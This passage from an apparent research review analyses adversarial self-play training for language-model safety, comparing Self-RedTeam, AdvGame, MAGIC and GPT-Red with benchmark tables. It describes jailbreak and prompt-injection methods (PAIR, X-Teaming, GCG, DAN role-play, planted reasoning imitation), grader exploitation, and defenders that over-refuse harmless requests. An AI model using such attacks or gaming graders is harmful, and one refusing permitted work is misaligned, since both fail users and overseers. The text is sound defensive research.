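The theorem promises safety and says nothing about helpfulness. A small game shows why that matters. The attacker can send one harmful request or one harmless request, and there are three possible defenders. With the theorem's scores (−1 for a harmful answer, 0 for a refusal and +1 for a helpful answer), the defender's rewards are:

| Defender | Harmful request | Harmless request |
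|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | 0 | 0 |
| Always complies | −1 | +1 |
| Tells them apart | 0 | +1 |

Suppose the attacker always sends the harmful request and the defender always refuses. The defender can't gain by switching, since no strategy earns more than 0 on a harmful request. The attacker can't gain either, since this defender earns 0 on both requests. The pair is therefore in equilibrium, even though the defender is useless. The defender that tells the requests apart is also in equilibrium with this attacker. Both defenders earn the same reward against it, so the reward doesn't favor the useful one during training.

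*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection in general form, showing that the theorem's game has equilibria ranging from a defender that always refuses to one that is always safe and as helpful as possible. Always refusing is an exact equilibrium only if the attacker sticks to requests on which no answer beats a refusal, but small departures from this make little difference. If the attacker in the small game sends the harmless request 5% of the time, a defender that tells the requests apart earns only 0.05 more on average than one that refuses both.

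With Self-RedTeam's training rewards for harm and refusal, both set to 1, the table becomes:

| Defender | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | +2 | 0 |
| Always complies | −2 | +2 |
| Tells them apart | +2 | +2 |

If the defender always refuses, the attacker now does best by sending the harmless request. The defender would then gain 2 by answering it, so only the defender that tells the requests apart, not the one that always refuses, can be part of an equilibrium. La Malfa and colleagues' result about useless equilibria therefore applies to the theorem's scores but not to the rewards that Self-RedTeam uses in training.

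The training rewards have a different weakness. Suppose the two requests look so alike that the defender can't tell them apart and can only choose how often to refuse. With the theorem's scores, it would always refuse and be safe. With the training rewards, it would refuse two times out of three and give harmful help a third of the time, because this earns an average of 2/3 on either request, more than any other mixture guarantees.

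The theorem guarantees safety because the defender receives no penalty for refusing. Once refusing harmless requests is penalised, safety depends on whether the defender can recognise harmful ones.

### Safe on average or safe every time

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and step 2 of the proof then works only if the defender's average reward on some prompt is below 0. Suppose that on one prompt the defender gives an excellent answer three times out of four, for +1, and a harmful answer otherwise, for −1, so its average is +0.5. If the defender earns 0 at equilibrium, the attacker gains nothing by sending this prompt. The occasional harmful answers then don't lower the defender's reward, so a Nash equilibrium allows them.

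Wen and colleagues close this gap in their theory for MAGIC by using a stricter condition, subgame-perfect equilibrium. The defender moves after seeing the prompt, so they require it to give a best response to each prompt, including prompts that the attacker never sends. An answer that scores below the best available one would lower its average reward for that prompt, so the defender never gives it. A refusal always scores at least 0, so the best answer does too. If every unsafe answer has a negative reward, every answer that the defender might give is therefore safe.

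The stricter condition also rules out the useless equilibrium in the first table, because always refusing is not the defender's best response to the harmless request, even if the attacker never sends that request.

But the condition is harder to meet in practice. During training, the defender gets direct feedback only on the prompts it receives. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that finding an exact subgame-perfect equilibrium is generally intractable for language models. MAGIC's alternating training only approximates one.

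### Does training meet the theorem's conditions?

Liu and colleagues write in an appendix that their theorem describes the defender at an equilibrium and does not guarantee that training will reach one. Two players that keep adapting to each other can cycle through the same strategies. Suppose the defender in the second table must either always refuse or always comply. If it refuses, the attacker switches to the harmless request. The defender then starts to comply, the attacker goes back to the harmful request, and the defender starts to refuse again.

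Self-RedTeam stopped after 200 training steps. By then, the defender was giving harmless answers to nearly all of its own attacker's prompts, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that it is close to the safe behaviour the theorem describes. Other attackers still found failures. PAIR, the rewording attack, succeeded 10.8% of the time against the trained Qwen2.5-14B, down from 21.8% before training. If the defender were at an equilibrium with an attacker able to write PAIR's prompts, and the judge were right, that rate would be zero.

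Wen and colleagues report that MAGIC's game stabilized as its attacker became harder to improve. That could be an equilibrium, but it could also mean the attacker was weak, which may be why MART's attacker ran out of successful prompts. A stronger test would freeze the defender and train several new attackers against it. If any did better than the original attacker, the original pair was not at an equilibrium.

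The proof also requires an attacker that can send any prompt to which the defender might respond unsafely. A language model can produce almost any text, but the chance of it producing a particular prompt may be far too small to matter. Self-RedTeam gives its attacker about 13,000 seeds. An attacker that would write a particular prompt once in a million attempts has about a 1.3% chance of writing it in 13,000 attempts. Training can make such a prompt more likely, but only if the attacker first succeeds with something similar. Jaques's expectation that the attacker will eventually cover every attack is therefore an assumption that the theorem doesn't prove.

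The theorem doesn't cover attacks spread over a conversation, because Self-RedTeam's attacker sends only a single message. X-Teaming, an automated multi-turn attack, succeeded on 66% of the harmful goals tested against the trained 14B model, down from 76%.

In the theorem, a safe answer is one that the judge approves. If the judge approves a harmful answer, the defender isn't penalized for giving it and the attacker isn't rewarded for eliciting it. Even at a perfect equilibrium, the defender can therefore still give any harmful answer that the judge misses.

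### Extra rewards and the zero-sum game

The theorem assumes that one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Self-RedTeam also rewards both roles for using the right format and rewards the attacker for staying faithful to its seed. These extra terms can interfere with step 3 of the proof. An attacker might pass up an unsafe answer it could elicit because asking for it would reduce its other rewards too much.

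Liu and colleagues respond by treating the extra terms as rules of the game. Both players must use the format. The attacker must also remain able to write harmless prompts, and the defender must not refuse harmless requests. The remaining rewards are still exactly opposed, so Liu and colleagues argue that the theorem holds against any attacker that follows the rules. Training approximates these rules with penalties, and the approximation improves as the penalties grow.

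However, step 1 relies on a defender that refuses everything, which the rule against refusing harmless requests forbids. A defender that refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one safely can repair the proof, because it follows the rule and never earns less than 0. But the repaired proof assumes that such a defender is possible, and building one is the purpose of the training.

The penalty for drifting from the original model also changes the game, but the appendix doesn't discuss it. Paulus and colleagues note that a similar penalty in AdvGame keeps the best solutions close to the models that training started from. If the original model tends to comply with some kind of harmful request, the penalty pulls the defender back towards complying.

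The theorem covers only zero-sum games, so it doesn't apply to AdvGame or to GPT-Red's training on planted instructions. In a game that isn't zero-sum, an attacker might gain nothing from a prompt that hurts the defender, so step 3 doesn't follow.

### The objection to one shared model

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing its own strategy while the other's stays the same. A single model playing both roles can't directly change one strategy alone, because any change to its parameters may affect both its attacks and its answers. La Malfa and colleagues argue that this makes the model drift towards agreeing with itself, which they call self-consistency. In their account, the attacker stops putting real pressure on the defender, and the game settles without finding the worst prompts. Wen and colleagues also cite the conflict between the two roles as a reason for using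 separate models.

The conflict can be written as a relation between two gradients. Let $g_A$ be the direction in which to change the parameters to improve the attacks, and $g_D$ the direction that improves the answers. If training takes a small step of size $\eta$ along $g_D$, the model's skill as an attacker changes by approximately

$$\eta\, g_A\cdot g_D.$$

If the product is negative, each update that trains the model as a defender makes it a slightly worse attacker, and vice versa. If the two roles have separate parameters, updating the defender doesn't change the attacker's skill.

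Sharing one model between the two roles also weakens the link between stable training and equilibrium. A shared model stops changing when $g_A+g_D=0$, which can happen when the two directions cancel even though both roles could still improve. Two separate models stop changing only when neither can improve by a small step. This still doesn't guarantee an equilibrium, because a completely different strategy might do better.

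The rest of the argument for self-consistency is less convincing. La Malfa and colleagues point out that after a successful defence, training makes the failed attack less likely, so the model avoids prompts that it already handles well. But a separate attacker would also learn to avoid attacks that fail. The two roles in Self-RedTeam also receive different instructions, so one set of parameters can produce quite different behaviour in each. The gradients show that the roles could interfere with each other, but experiments are needed to determine whether they interfere enough to matter.

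### Separate adapters

La Malfa and colleagues propose Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, a compromise between using one model for both roles and using a separate model for each. They freeze the original model and give each role its own adapter, a small set of extra parameters that modifies the model's behaviour. The adapters use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which replaces a large matrix $W$ with $W+BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are much smaller matrices. Only $B$ and $A$ are trained. For the 14B model, the largest adapters added 250 million parameters, about 2% of the total.

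They compared this method with Self-RedTeam on three sizes of Qwen2.5, using mostly the same training setup. The percentages below are the share of disguised harmful requests in WildGuardTest that the models answered harmfully. The last column covers all seven of their measures of how well a model resists harmful requests.

| Model | Original | Self-RedTeam | Separate adapters | Adapters against Self-RedTeam on seven measures |
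|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 28.2% | 23.4% | 12.2% | Better on 7 |
| 7B | 27.9% | 17.8% | 16.9% | Better on 3, worse on 3, equal on 1 |
| 14B | 14.6% | 11.6% | 13.1% | Better on 2, worse on 5 |

The adapters clearly helped the smallest model. At 7B the results were mixed, and at 14B Self-RedTeam was ahead on most measures. If shared parameters were a serious obstacle in general, the adapters should have clearly helped the larger models too.

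The adapter results also depend on adapter size and training length. La Malfa and colleagues tested several combinations, and their main table contains one for each model. At 3B, both versions trained for only 50 steps did slightly worse than Self-RedTeam on WildGuardTest. One 7B run collapsed, giving harmful answers to 80.7% of the disguised requests and properly answering only 3.2% of a set of harmless ones.

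The evidence about attackers is stronger. La Malfa and colleagues gave each trained attacker 100 harmful requests to use against the original model. At 3B, the attacker with its own adapter succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 18% for Self-RedTeam's attacker. At 7B, the rates were 24% and 9%. They also tested each method's attacker against the other method's defender. The adapter attackers beat Self-RedTeam's defenders 17% of the time at 3B and 18% at 7B, while Self-RedTeam's attackers beat the adapter defenders 6% of the time at both sizes.

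This could be because sharing parameters weakened the attacker, but there are other explanations. GPT-5.4, which judged the attacks, found that Self-RedTeam's 3B attacker often gave advice on improving a prompt instead of writing the prompt. That suggests the small model had lost some ability to follow its instructions. Its average score on five reasoning tests had also fallen, from 74.5% to 67.1%, while the adapter version scored 73.8%.

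The damage could come from retraining every parameter of a small model, whether or not the two roles share them. The adapter method separates the roles and also freezes the original model, so we can't tell from the comparison which change helped. La Malfa and colleagues didn't include a useful control, a single adapter trained in both roles on the same frozen model.

### Measuring the conflict

In October 2026, several of the same researchers, this time with Liu and Jaques as co-authors, measured the conflict directly. They calculated the two gradients for conversations based on 250 harmful goals and 250 harmless prompts (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026, *Reflections and Fragments*, appendix). They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer and larger model than those in the earlier experiments.

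Cosine similarity measures how closely two gradient directions align. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for exact opposites. When the original model played both roles with shared parameters, the average cosine similarity on harmful prompts was −0.010. It was negative in 66% of conversations, compared with the 50% expected from unrelated gradients. On harmless prompts, the average was −0.007.

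Two checks suggest that the opposed rewards cause this. When the researchers paired the attacker's gradient from one harmful conversation with the defender's from another, the average was +0.001. When they ignored the rewards and made each role's own text more likely, the average was +0.059.

The conflict is therefore real but very small. A cosine of −0.010 is an angle of about 90.6 degrees, so the two updates are almost perpendicular. According to the October paper, the conflict reduces the squared length of the combined update by 0.9%, which is less than half a percent of its length. The size of the conflict depends on how training assigns credit. When training rewarded only the final verdict on a conversation, the cosine on harmful prompts was −0.057, about six times as large. For two updates of equal length, that would still shorten the combined update by only about 3%.

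These figures neither support nor rule out the claim in *The Attacker in the Mirror* that conflicting gradients leave the model in a stagnant middle ground. The researchers measured the shared-parameter conflict on a model that had not been through self-play, and didn't track the conflict through a shared training run. A small but steady conflict could add up over many steps. It could also matter more late in training, when each role has less left to learn.

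### The case for sharing parameters

Even La Malfa and colleagues accept in their May paper that sharing parameters improves stability and performance. The collapsed 7B run is an example of the instability that adapters can cause, and the 14B results suggest that sharing parameters does not necessarily weaken the defender.

The two roles may also draw on the same useful knowledge. An attacker has to understand which requests are harmful and what makes a disguise convincing, and a defender needs to understand much of the same. The cosine of +0.059 without rewards fits this idea, because it means that learning to produce one role's text tends to help with the other's. This is weak evidence, since both roles were also writing about the same subject in the same conversation.

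Saving memory is a good reason to prefer one model over two complete ones, but a much weaker reason to prefer one model over adapters. Both adapters use the same frozen model, so a second role adds few parameters. The developer can also leave the attacker's adapter out of the released model, which partly answers Paulus and colleagues' worry about deploying a defender that has learned to write attacks.

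## Is a jointly trained defender more robust?

Jointly trained defenders resist attacks better than the models they started from, but almost any safety training has that effect. To show that joint training itself helps, researchers have to compare a defender trained against a learning attacker with an otherwise identical one trained against a fixed attacker. Three teams have run something close to this comparison, and each found that the learning attacker generally produced a more robust defender. The gain varies a lot, and it shrinks or disappears on some attacks unlike those used in training.

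### Self-RedTeam and a defender trained alone

Liu and colleagues trained five models: Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B, and a copy of that Llama model without its safety training. All the runs used the same 26,000 plain requests from WildJailbreak and rewards based on WildGuard's labels. In the "defender-only" control runs, the model never plays the attacker and learns from a fixed set of requests. They ran both self-play and defender-only training with and without the supervised examples that protect conversational quality.

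The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-14B. The first four columns show the share of disguised harmful requests that got a harmful answer, and the last shows the share of suspicious-looking but harmless requests that the model answered.

| Training | WildJailbreak | WildGuardTest | HarmBench | DAN | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 74.2% | 16.9% | 13.1% | 21.7% | 99.2% |
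| Defender-only | 51.4% | 9.4% | 8.3% | 12.2% | 98.3% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 5.4% | 4.6% | 4.0% | 95.5% |
| Defender-only, supervised data | 50.5% | 12.2% | 8.4% | 10.4% | 98.8% |
| Self-play, supervised data | 37.2% | 8.0% | 6.4% | 10.6% | 96.9% |

The WildJailbreak test uses disguised requests from the same collection as the plain training requests. The HarmBench test has 1,500 attacks that 15 methods had already generated, mostly against older models. DAN is a set of prompts that tell a model to play a character with no rules.

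Without supervised data, self-play did better than defender-only training on all four attack tests, but its compliance with harmless requests was about three points lower. With supervised data, which Liu and colleagues recommend, self-play had a 13-point advantage on WildJailbreak and no advantage on DAN.

The other four models show a similar pattern. Each cell below gives two attack success rates, the first after self-play and the second after defender-only training, both with supervised data.

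| Model | WildJailbreak | WildGuardTest | HarmBench | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.9% / 65.5% | 24.5% / 30.0% | 17.8% / 19.3% | 33.0% / 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9% / 56.6% | 17.9% / 20.2% | 16.1% / 15.9% | 22.2% / 21.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.4% / 25.9% | 9.4% / 10.2% | 14.4% / 13.7% | 23.9% / 23.0% |
| Llama without safety training | 24.0% / 43.2% | 13.8% / 25.1% | 22.1% / 26.0% | 39.6% / 45.2% |

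Self-play did better for every model on WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest. On HarmBench and DAN, the two methods were roughly level for the 7B Qwen model and the ordinary Llama model. WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest are also the tests closest to self-play's training, since WildJailbreak shares a source with the seeds and WildGuardTest comes from the project that built the judge.

The Llama model without safety training gained the most, but it also became more likely to refuse. It answered 80.6% of the harmless requests after self-play, compared with 89.4% after defender-only training. Its WildJailbreak result varied by about 8 points either way across eight checkpoints, so differences of a point or two in the table mean little.

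A bigger problem with the control is that defender-only training uses only the original requests, while Self-RedTeam's attacker rewrites half of them. Self-play also gives the model 50% more training examples. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to an attacker that keeps adapting, but training on disguised requests might have had much the same effect even if the attacker had never improved.

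### A learning attacker and a frozen one

Paulus and colleagues ran the missing control for AdvGame, their system with two separate models, using Qwen2.5-7B as the defender. In one version, they rewarded the attacker only for writing in the required format and kept the rest of the method the same, so the attacker still rewrote requests but never got better at breaking the defender.

| Defender | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench |
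|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69.6% | 36.3% | 31.6% |
| Trained against the fixed attacker | 16.6% | 15.0% | 5.1% |
| Trained against the learning attacker | 8.5% | 10.3% | 4.7% |

Letting the attacker learn halved the remaining failures on WildJailbreak and removed about a third of those on DAN, but made almost no difference on HarmBench. General ability was about the same either way.

On WildJailbreak, the attack success rate fell by 61 points, and 53 of those points came from training the defender against a fixed attacker. A developer who already trains on rewritten requests with a good judge should therefore gain less from joint training than a comparison with the original model suggests.

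Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI ran a version of the experiment with a stronger model and a different kind of attack, training a small model from the GPT-5 series to resist direct prompt injections. They compared three attackers: a frozen language model, the same kind of frozen model that could also test drafts on the defender, and an attacker trained through self-play. On tests kept out of training, the defender that faced the self-play attacker improved fastest and finished as the most robust.

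This is a stricter test of joint training than the one in the AdvGame paper, because a frozen attacker that can test its drafts still adapts each attack to the current defender. However, it can't apply what it learns to the next attack. The result suggests that building up skill across attacks matters.

### AdvGame and Self-RedTeam compared

Paulus and colleagues also compared their defenders with Self-RedTeam's. For Qwen2.5-7B they used the model Liu and colleagues had released, and for Llama 3.1 8B they trained one themselves with Liu and colleagues' public code. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was harmful, rather than whether it was a refusal.

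| Model | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% | 38.6% | 100.0% |
| Qwen, Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| Qwen, AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% | 94.4% |
| Llama, original | 25.0% | 58.6% | 49.3% | 29.7% | 98.8% |
| Llama, Self-RedTeam | 14.9% | 11.5% | 32.3% | 9.8% | 72.8% |
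| Llama, AdvGame | 7.4% | 6.4% | 42.0% | 2.1% | 69.9% |

AdvGame's defender was more robust on every test except DAN with Llama. Paulus and colleagues describe its drop in compliance with harmless requests as slight, which is fair for Qwen. But the Llama model refused or failed to answer 30% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, up from about 1%. On XSTest, the set of safe questions that sound unsafe, the same Llama model improved from 84.4% to 88.0%. The over-refusal therefore depends on how the harmless request is written, and a single test can miss it.

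The Llama comparison may also be unfair to Self-RedTeam, because the retrained copy may not reproduce the full method. The copy scored 13.1% on AlpacaEval 2, which compares answer quality, while Liu and colleagues report 21.4% for their own model and 17.7% for their version without supervised data. The Qwen comparison doesn't have this problem.

AdvGame's lead on Qwen has several possible causes. It trained for up to 48 hours on 16 GPUs, while Self-RedTeam took about two to four hours on four. Paulus and colleagues also built a variant closer to Self-RedTeam. It uses the GRPO algorithm and a judge that scores answers, but still has two models with separate goals. Attacks on this variant succeeded 14.9% of the time on HarmBench, 22.3% on WildJailbreak and 31.7% on DAN. On HarmBench and DAN that is only slightly better than Self-RedTeam, so separating the two players explains little of AdvGame's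 lead on those tests. More of it seems to come from comparing answers in pairs and from using averaged models to write the training data.

### Latent adversarial training and circuit breakers

Liu and colleagues also compared Self-RedTeam with two methods that need no attacker model, latent adversarial training and circuit breakers. Circuit breakers, a 2024 method, also work on a model's internal state, but they need no perturbation. Training pushes the internal state that would lead to a harmful answer away from its original direction, so that the answer breaks down before it becomes useful. A second part of the training keeps the internal state for harmless requests where it was.

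| Defence | Llama: WildJailbreak | Llama: HarmBench | Llama: XSTest answered | Qwen 7B: WildJailbreak | Qwen 7B: HarmBench | Qwen 7B: XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 25.9% | 92.4% | 86.4% | 27.8% | 94.8% |
| Self-RedTeam | 19.2% | 13.8% | 94.8% | 48.4% | 16.5% | 96.4% |
| Latent adversarial training | 13.8% | 2.3% | 0.4% | 22.8% | 2.5% | 55.2% |
| Circuit breakers | 31.2% | 10.5% | 93.6% | 86.5% | 28.9% | 95.2% |

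Latent adversarial training gave the lowest attack success rates on both models but left them unfit for ordinary use. The Llama model answered only one of XSTest's 250 safe questions, and its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 24.7% to 9.7%.

A collapse that complete looks as much like a failed setup as a property of the method. Sheshadri and colleagues' Llama 3 model still answered nearly all harmless requests after such training, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method is sensitive to details such as which layers it targets. The same overtrained Llama model also answered 82.4% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, so it had not learned to refuse everything. The comparison shows that Self-RedTeam is easier to apply, since Liu and colleagues moved it from Llama to Qwen without changing the main settings, but not that it would beat a well-tuned version of latent adversarial training.

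Circuit breakers produced no measurable benefit for Qwen. The gains on Llama were larger than Liu and colleagues suggest in calling them modest. Circuit breakers beat Self-RedTeam on HarmBench and, by a wide margin, on DAN (5.0% against 21.3%). They also raised Llama's AlpacaEval 2 score slightly, to 25.7%. Self-RedTeam was better on WildJailbreak and on plain harmful requests. On these scores alone, the choice between the two defences for that Llama model is close.

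### What the defender loses

Training against an attacker left Self-RedTeam's models with the same general knowledge but made them worse at following instructions. Qwen2.5-14B's score on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, stayed at 78.9%. IFEval measures how often a model obeys instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. On its strictest measure, the share of prompts with every instruction followed, the 14B model fell from 80.4% to 69.1% after self-play. Supervised data brought it back only to 74.3%. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 77.3% to 54.7%, then recovered to 69.3%.

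Joint training probably did not cause the drop in scores. Defender-only training also lowered the 14B model's IFEval score, to 68.5%, and its AlpacaEval 2 score fell nearly as low as after self-play. Self-play without the private reasoning step left the IFEval score almost unchanged, at 79.9%. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from the format in which the models learned to reason and answer, regardless of which attacks they trained on.

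The supervised examples restored the 14B model's AlpacaEval 2 score, but they also raised the attack success rate from 27.2% to 37.2% on WildJailbreak and from 4.0% to 10.6% on DAN. On the 7B model, the DAN rate rose from 5.8% to 22.2%. The examples seem to return the defender towards its old answers in general, including some of the unsafe ones. For Llama, even supervised data did not fully restore the AlpacaEval 2 score, which was 21.4% compared with 24.7% before training.

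Liu and colleagues kept the private reasoning partly to limit Llama's over-refusal, but dropping it would have been a better trade-off for Qwen. The 14B Qwen model trained by self-play without private reasoning had a WildJailbreak rate of 30.8% and kept its conversational quality with no supervised data.

### Attacks that respond to the defender

The tests described so far use fixed lists of prompts. Liu and colleagues also ran three automated attacks that adapt to the target model: PAIR, AutoDAN and X-Teaming. AutoDAN evolves readable attacks by keeping and recombining the ones that come closest to working. X-Teaming plans a conversation and steers it towards the harmful goal over three turns.

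| Model | X-Teaming | PAIR | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, before → after | 88% → 62% | 29.7% → 14.8% | 51.8% → 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before → after | 88% → 80% | 30.5% → 18.5% | 55.5% → 33.6% |

PAIR is the attack most similar to Self-RedTeam's attacker, since both rewrite a single message in ordinary language, and the trained defence transferred to it fairly well. X-Teaming, which attacks through conversation, still broke the 7B model on 80% of harmful goals, down from 88%. The test had only 50 goals, so the difference is four goals and could be chance. Self-RedTeam's attacker never holds a conversation, which may explain why its defender learned so little about resisting such attacks.

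Liu and colleagues ran these attacks on the original and final models but not on the defender-only ones. The results therefore show that the whole training procedure helps against attackers that adapt, but not how much joint training contributes.

Paulus and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on both Self-RedTeam and AdvGame. Against Qwen2.5-7B, PAIR's success rate was 45.0% before training, 37.2% after Self-RedTeam and 7.2% after AdvGame. For TAP, which explores several lines of rewording at once, the rates were 48.8%, 40.3% and 10.0%. AdvGame had no advantage over Self-RedTeam against GCG's token strings, for which the rates were 61.6%, 23.4% and 25.3%. AdvGame's attacker writes natural language, and Paulus and colleagues say that they deliberately left unreadable attacks to other defences, such as filters that detect improbable text.

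AdvGame's own attacker, given ten tries at each request, succeeded 11.3% of the time against the finished Qwen defender. That is slightly higher than the rates for PAIR and TAP, and less than half the rate for GCG. So the defender's robustness extends beyond the attacker it trained with, at least among attacks in readable language. The kind of text an attack uses matters more than whether the defender trained against that particular attacker.

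### Do the gains depend on the judge?

A defender trained on WildGuard's judgments might learn to score well with WildGuard without becoming more robust. Many of Self-RedTeam's test scores also come from WildGuard, so those scores can't rule this out. Liu and colleagues give three replies.

The first is that the gains hold when a different judge is used in training. They retrained Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen3Guard, a classifier from another developer, and scored the result with WildGuard. If the original gains had come from exploiting WildGuard's quirks, this model should have scored worse. It did better than the WildGuard-trained model on 8 of 11 measures, with a WildJailbreak rate of 44.1% compared with 48.9%. This is good evidence that the gains don't depend on one classifier's quirks, but weaker evidence that they don't depend on errors both classifiers make.

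Their second reply is that the adaptive attacks use other judges. GPT-4o scored X-Teaming, and the HarmBench classifier scored PAIR and AutoDAN. Attack success fell in every case, though only barely for multi-turn attacks on the 7B model.

The last reply is that four of the tests, including DAN and XSTest, have predefined labels and need no guard model, and that Self-RedTeam improves on all four. Both claims are doubtful. The labels record whether a request is harmful, but the model's answer still has to be judged, and Liu and colleagues describe using a harmfulness or refusal classifier to do that. Llama 3.1 8B also got slightly worse on one of the four, StrongREJECT, where its rate of safe responses fell from 97.1% to 95.8%.

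The AdvGame paper provides a better check than any of the three, because a rival team, Paulus and colleagues, did the testing with another judge. Liu and colleagues found that self-play cut the success rate of attacks on Qwen2.5-7B by a relative 43% on WildJailbreak, 41% on WildGuardTest and 42% on HarmBench. With GPT-4o as judge, Paulus and colleagues' figures work out at 41%, 43% and 47%. These figures match closely enough to dismiss the idea that the gains are mainly an artefact. The exception is DAN, where Liu and colleagues reported a fall from 39.0% to 22.2%, but Paulus and colleagues measured 36.3% both before and after self-play.

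GPT-4o is still a language model, so human labels would be more conclusive than its judgments. MART's measured improvement was much smaller with human labels than with the automated judge.

The judge's grading method also affected AdvGame. When Paulus and colleagues had the judge give separate scores instead of making comparisons, the training rewards looked better, but the defender did worse on the outside tests. They take this as a sign that separate scores are easier to exploit.

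Scoring direct prompt injections depends less on a judge model, but the programs that check them also make errors. Some of OpenAI's attackers found requests for which the rule was ambiguous and the checking program counted a reasonable answer as a violation. OpenAI later revised these scenarios to remove ambiguity and make the grader harder to exploit.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which trained on attacks from the finished GPT-Red, is the best-known model to benefit from joint training.

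In its announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI reports that Sol had six times fewer failures on the company's hardest direct prompt injection benchmark than OpenAI's best model from four months earlier. Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections.

That second number measures robustness to the attacker whose attacks were in the training data. Other tests moved further from the training data, and the results were less perfect:

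- GPT-Red's planted instructions, in scenarios modelled on the Gray Swan contest for attacking agents, succeeded more often than its direct injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna.
- On known attacks hidden in search results and tool outputs, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol resisted 91.0%, compared with 69.7% for GPT-5.4. On a similar test with connected services such as email, Sol scored 100%, but GPT-5.5 already had.
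- Wallace and colleagues kept back GPT-Red's strongest attacks, along with whole datasets and the entire field of coding agents. GPT-5.6's resistance on these sets ranged from just over 50% to 89%.
- When they replayed the human attacks from the Gray Swan contest, GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, apart from one that the grader had wrongly marked as a success.

The figures for the strongest attacks are low partly because Wallace and colleagues chose attacks that had already worked well on other models. The perfect score on human attacks is biased in the opposite direction, because people wrote those attacks in 2025 for other models and had no chance to revise them for GPT-5.6.

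The rates in the first item are averages over attempts. If each attempt had an independent 3.77% chance of success, an attacker with 20 tries would succeed at least once 54% of the time. At 0.05% per attempt, that would fall to 1%. Successes probably cluster in the easier scenarios, so the risk from repeated attempts will be lower than this in some settings and higher in others. TechRepublic notes that the rates do not give the probability of a breach in practice.

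OpenAI has not published results for a GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the progress came from those attacks. A comparison with GPT-5.1 helps a little. That model had a lot of robustness training, but none of it used attacks from a strong automated attacker. GPT-Red's predecessors discovered a class of attack in which planted text imitates the model's own reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. A general increase in ability is unlikely to produce such a large jump on one class of attack, but targeted training could.

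The other comparison is on jailbreaks, where GPT-Red had relatively little training, as it did on multi-turn conversations. The system card reports a test of the model, without its surrounding safeguards, against difficult multi-turn jailbreaks from OpenAI's internal red-teaming. Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5, so the sharp rise in robustness to the attacks GPT-Red had concentrated on did not spread to jailbreaks. This is the pattern to expect if GPT-Red's attacks caused the improvement. OpenAI calls the jailbreak results directional because it is still changing the test.

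In the same announcement, OpenAI says that it tested GPT-5.6 for over-refusal on purpose-built tasks and that the model's normal abilities were unaffected, but it gives no numbers. OpenAI also ran all the tests above itself, including those that used attacks from outside the company.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as "significantly more robust" than GPT-5.6 Sol to both prompt injections and jailbreaks, including in longer interactions. It credits new robustness training for the progress on jailbreaks but doesn't say whether an attacker learned alongside the model. It also reports safer answers and fewer needless refusals. In its account of the preparations for Astra, OpenAI says that GPT-5.6's gains against misuse for hacking came largely from classifiers and other safeguards around the model, and that it put more work into the model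 itself for Astra. An attack on the finished product tests all of these layers at once, so if the attack fails, the model's training can't be given all the credit.

### Fixed benchmarks and attackers who adapt

Much of the evidence for joint training comes from tests on fixed sets of attacks, which have been a poor guide to robustness. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues chose an attack suited to each defence, gave it plenty of computing power and let it adapt. Their methods included search, reinforcement learning and a contest with more than 500 people. Most of the defences then failed over 90% of the time. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, so a faulty judge doesn't explain the result.

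One of the defences was a model trained to resist prompt injection. Attacks on it had a reported success rate of 2% on a fixed benchmark, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time on the same kind of task. Circuit breakers failed on every HarmBench request when the attacker was trained by reinforcement learning. In Liu and colleagues' test with ready-made attacks, circuit breakers on Llama had failed on only 10.5%.

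A low score on a fixed set therefore shows that a model withstands those particular attacks, but it is very little evidence of what a determined attacker could do. A high score does prove that the model is weak. The same limits apply to the WildJailbreak, WildGuardTest, HarmBench and DAN figures for jointly trained models, which are useful for comparing training methods that had equally little exposure to the test but are poor estimates of the risk after release.

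Nasr and colleagues' explanation of the failures supports joint training. Three of the 12 defences trained a model on attacks prepared in advance, and all three failed. Likewise, adversarial training had given image classifiers meaningful robustness only when it optimised new attacks against the current model inside the training loop. Joint training does this with a learned attacker. Nasr and colleagues add that the robustness covers only the kinds of attack used in the loop, which fits AdvGame's weakness to GCG, Self-RedTeam's weakness to conversations, and GPT-5.6's unchanged resistance to jailbreaks.

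None of the 12 defenses was a chat model trained jointly with an attacker model. The closest was a prompt injection detector trained with a min-max objective against attacks that adapted to it. Its reported miss rate was near zero, but the new attack got past it every time. Training against an adaptive attacker is evidently not enough to make a defender robust if the attacker is too weak or too narrow.

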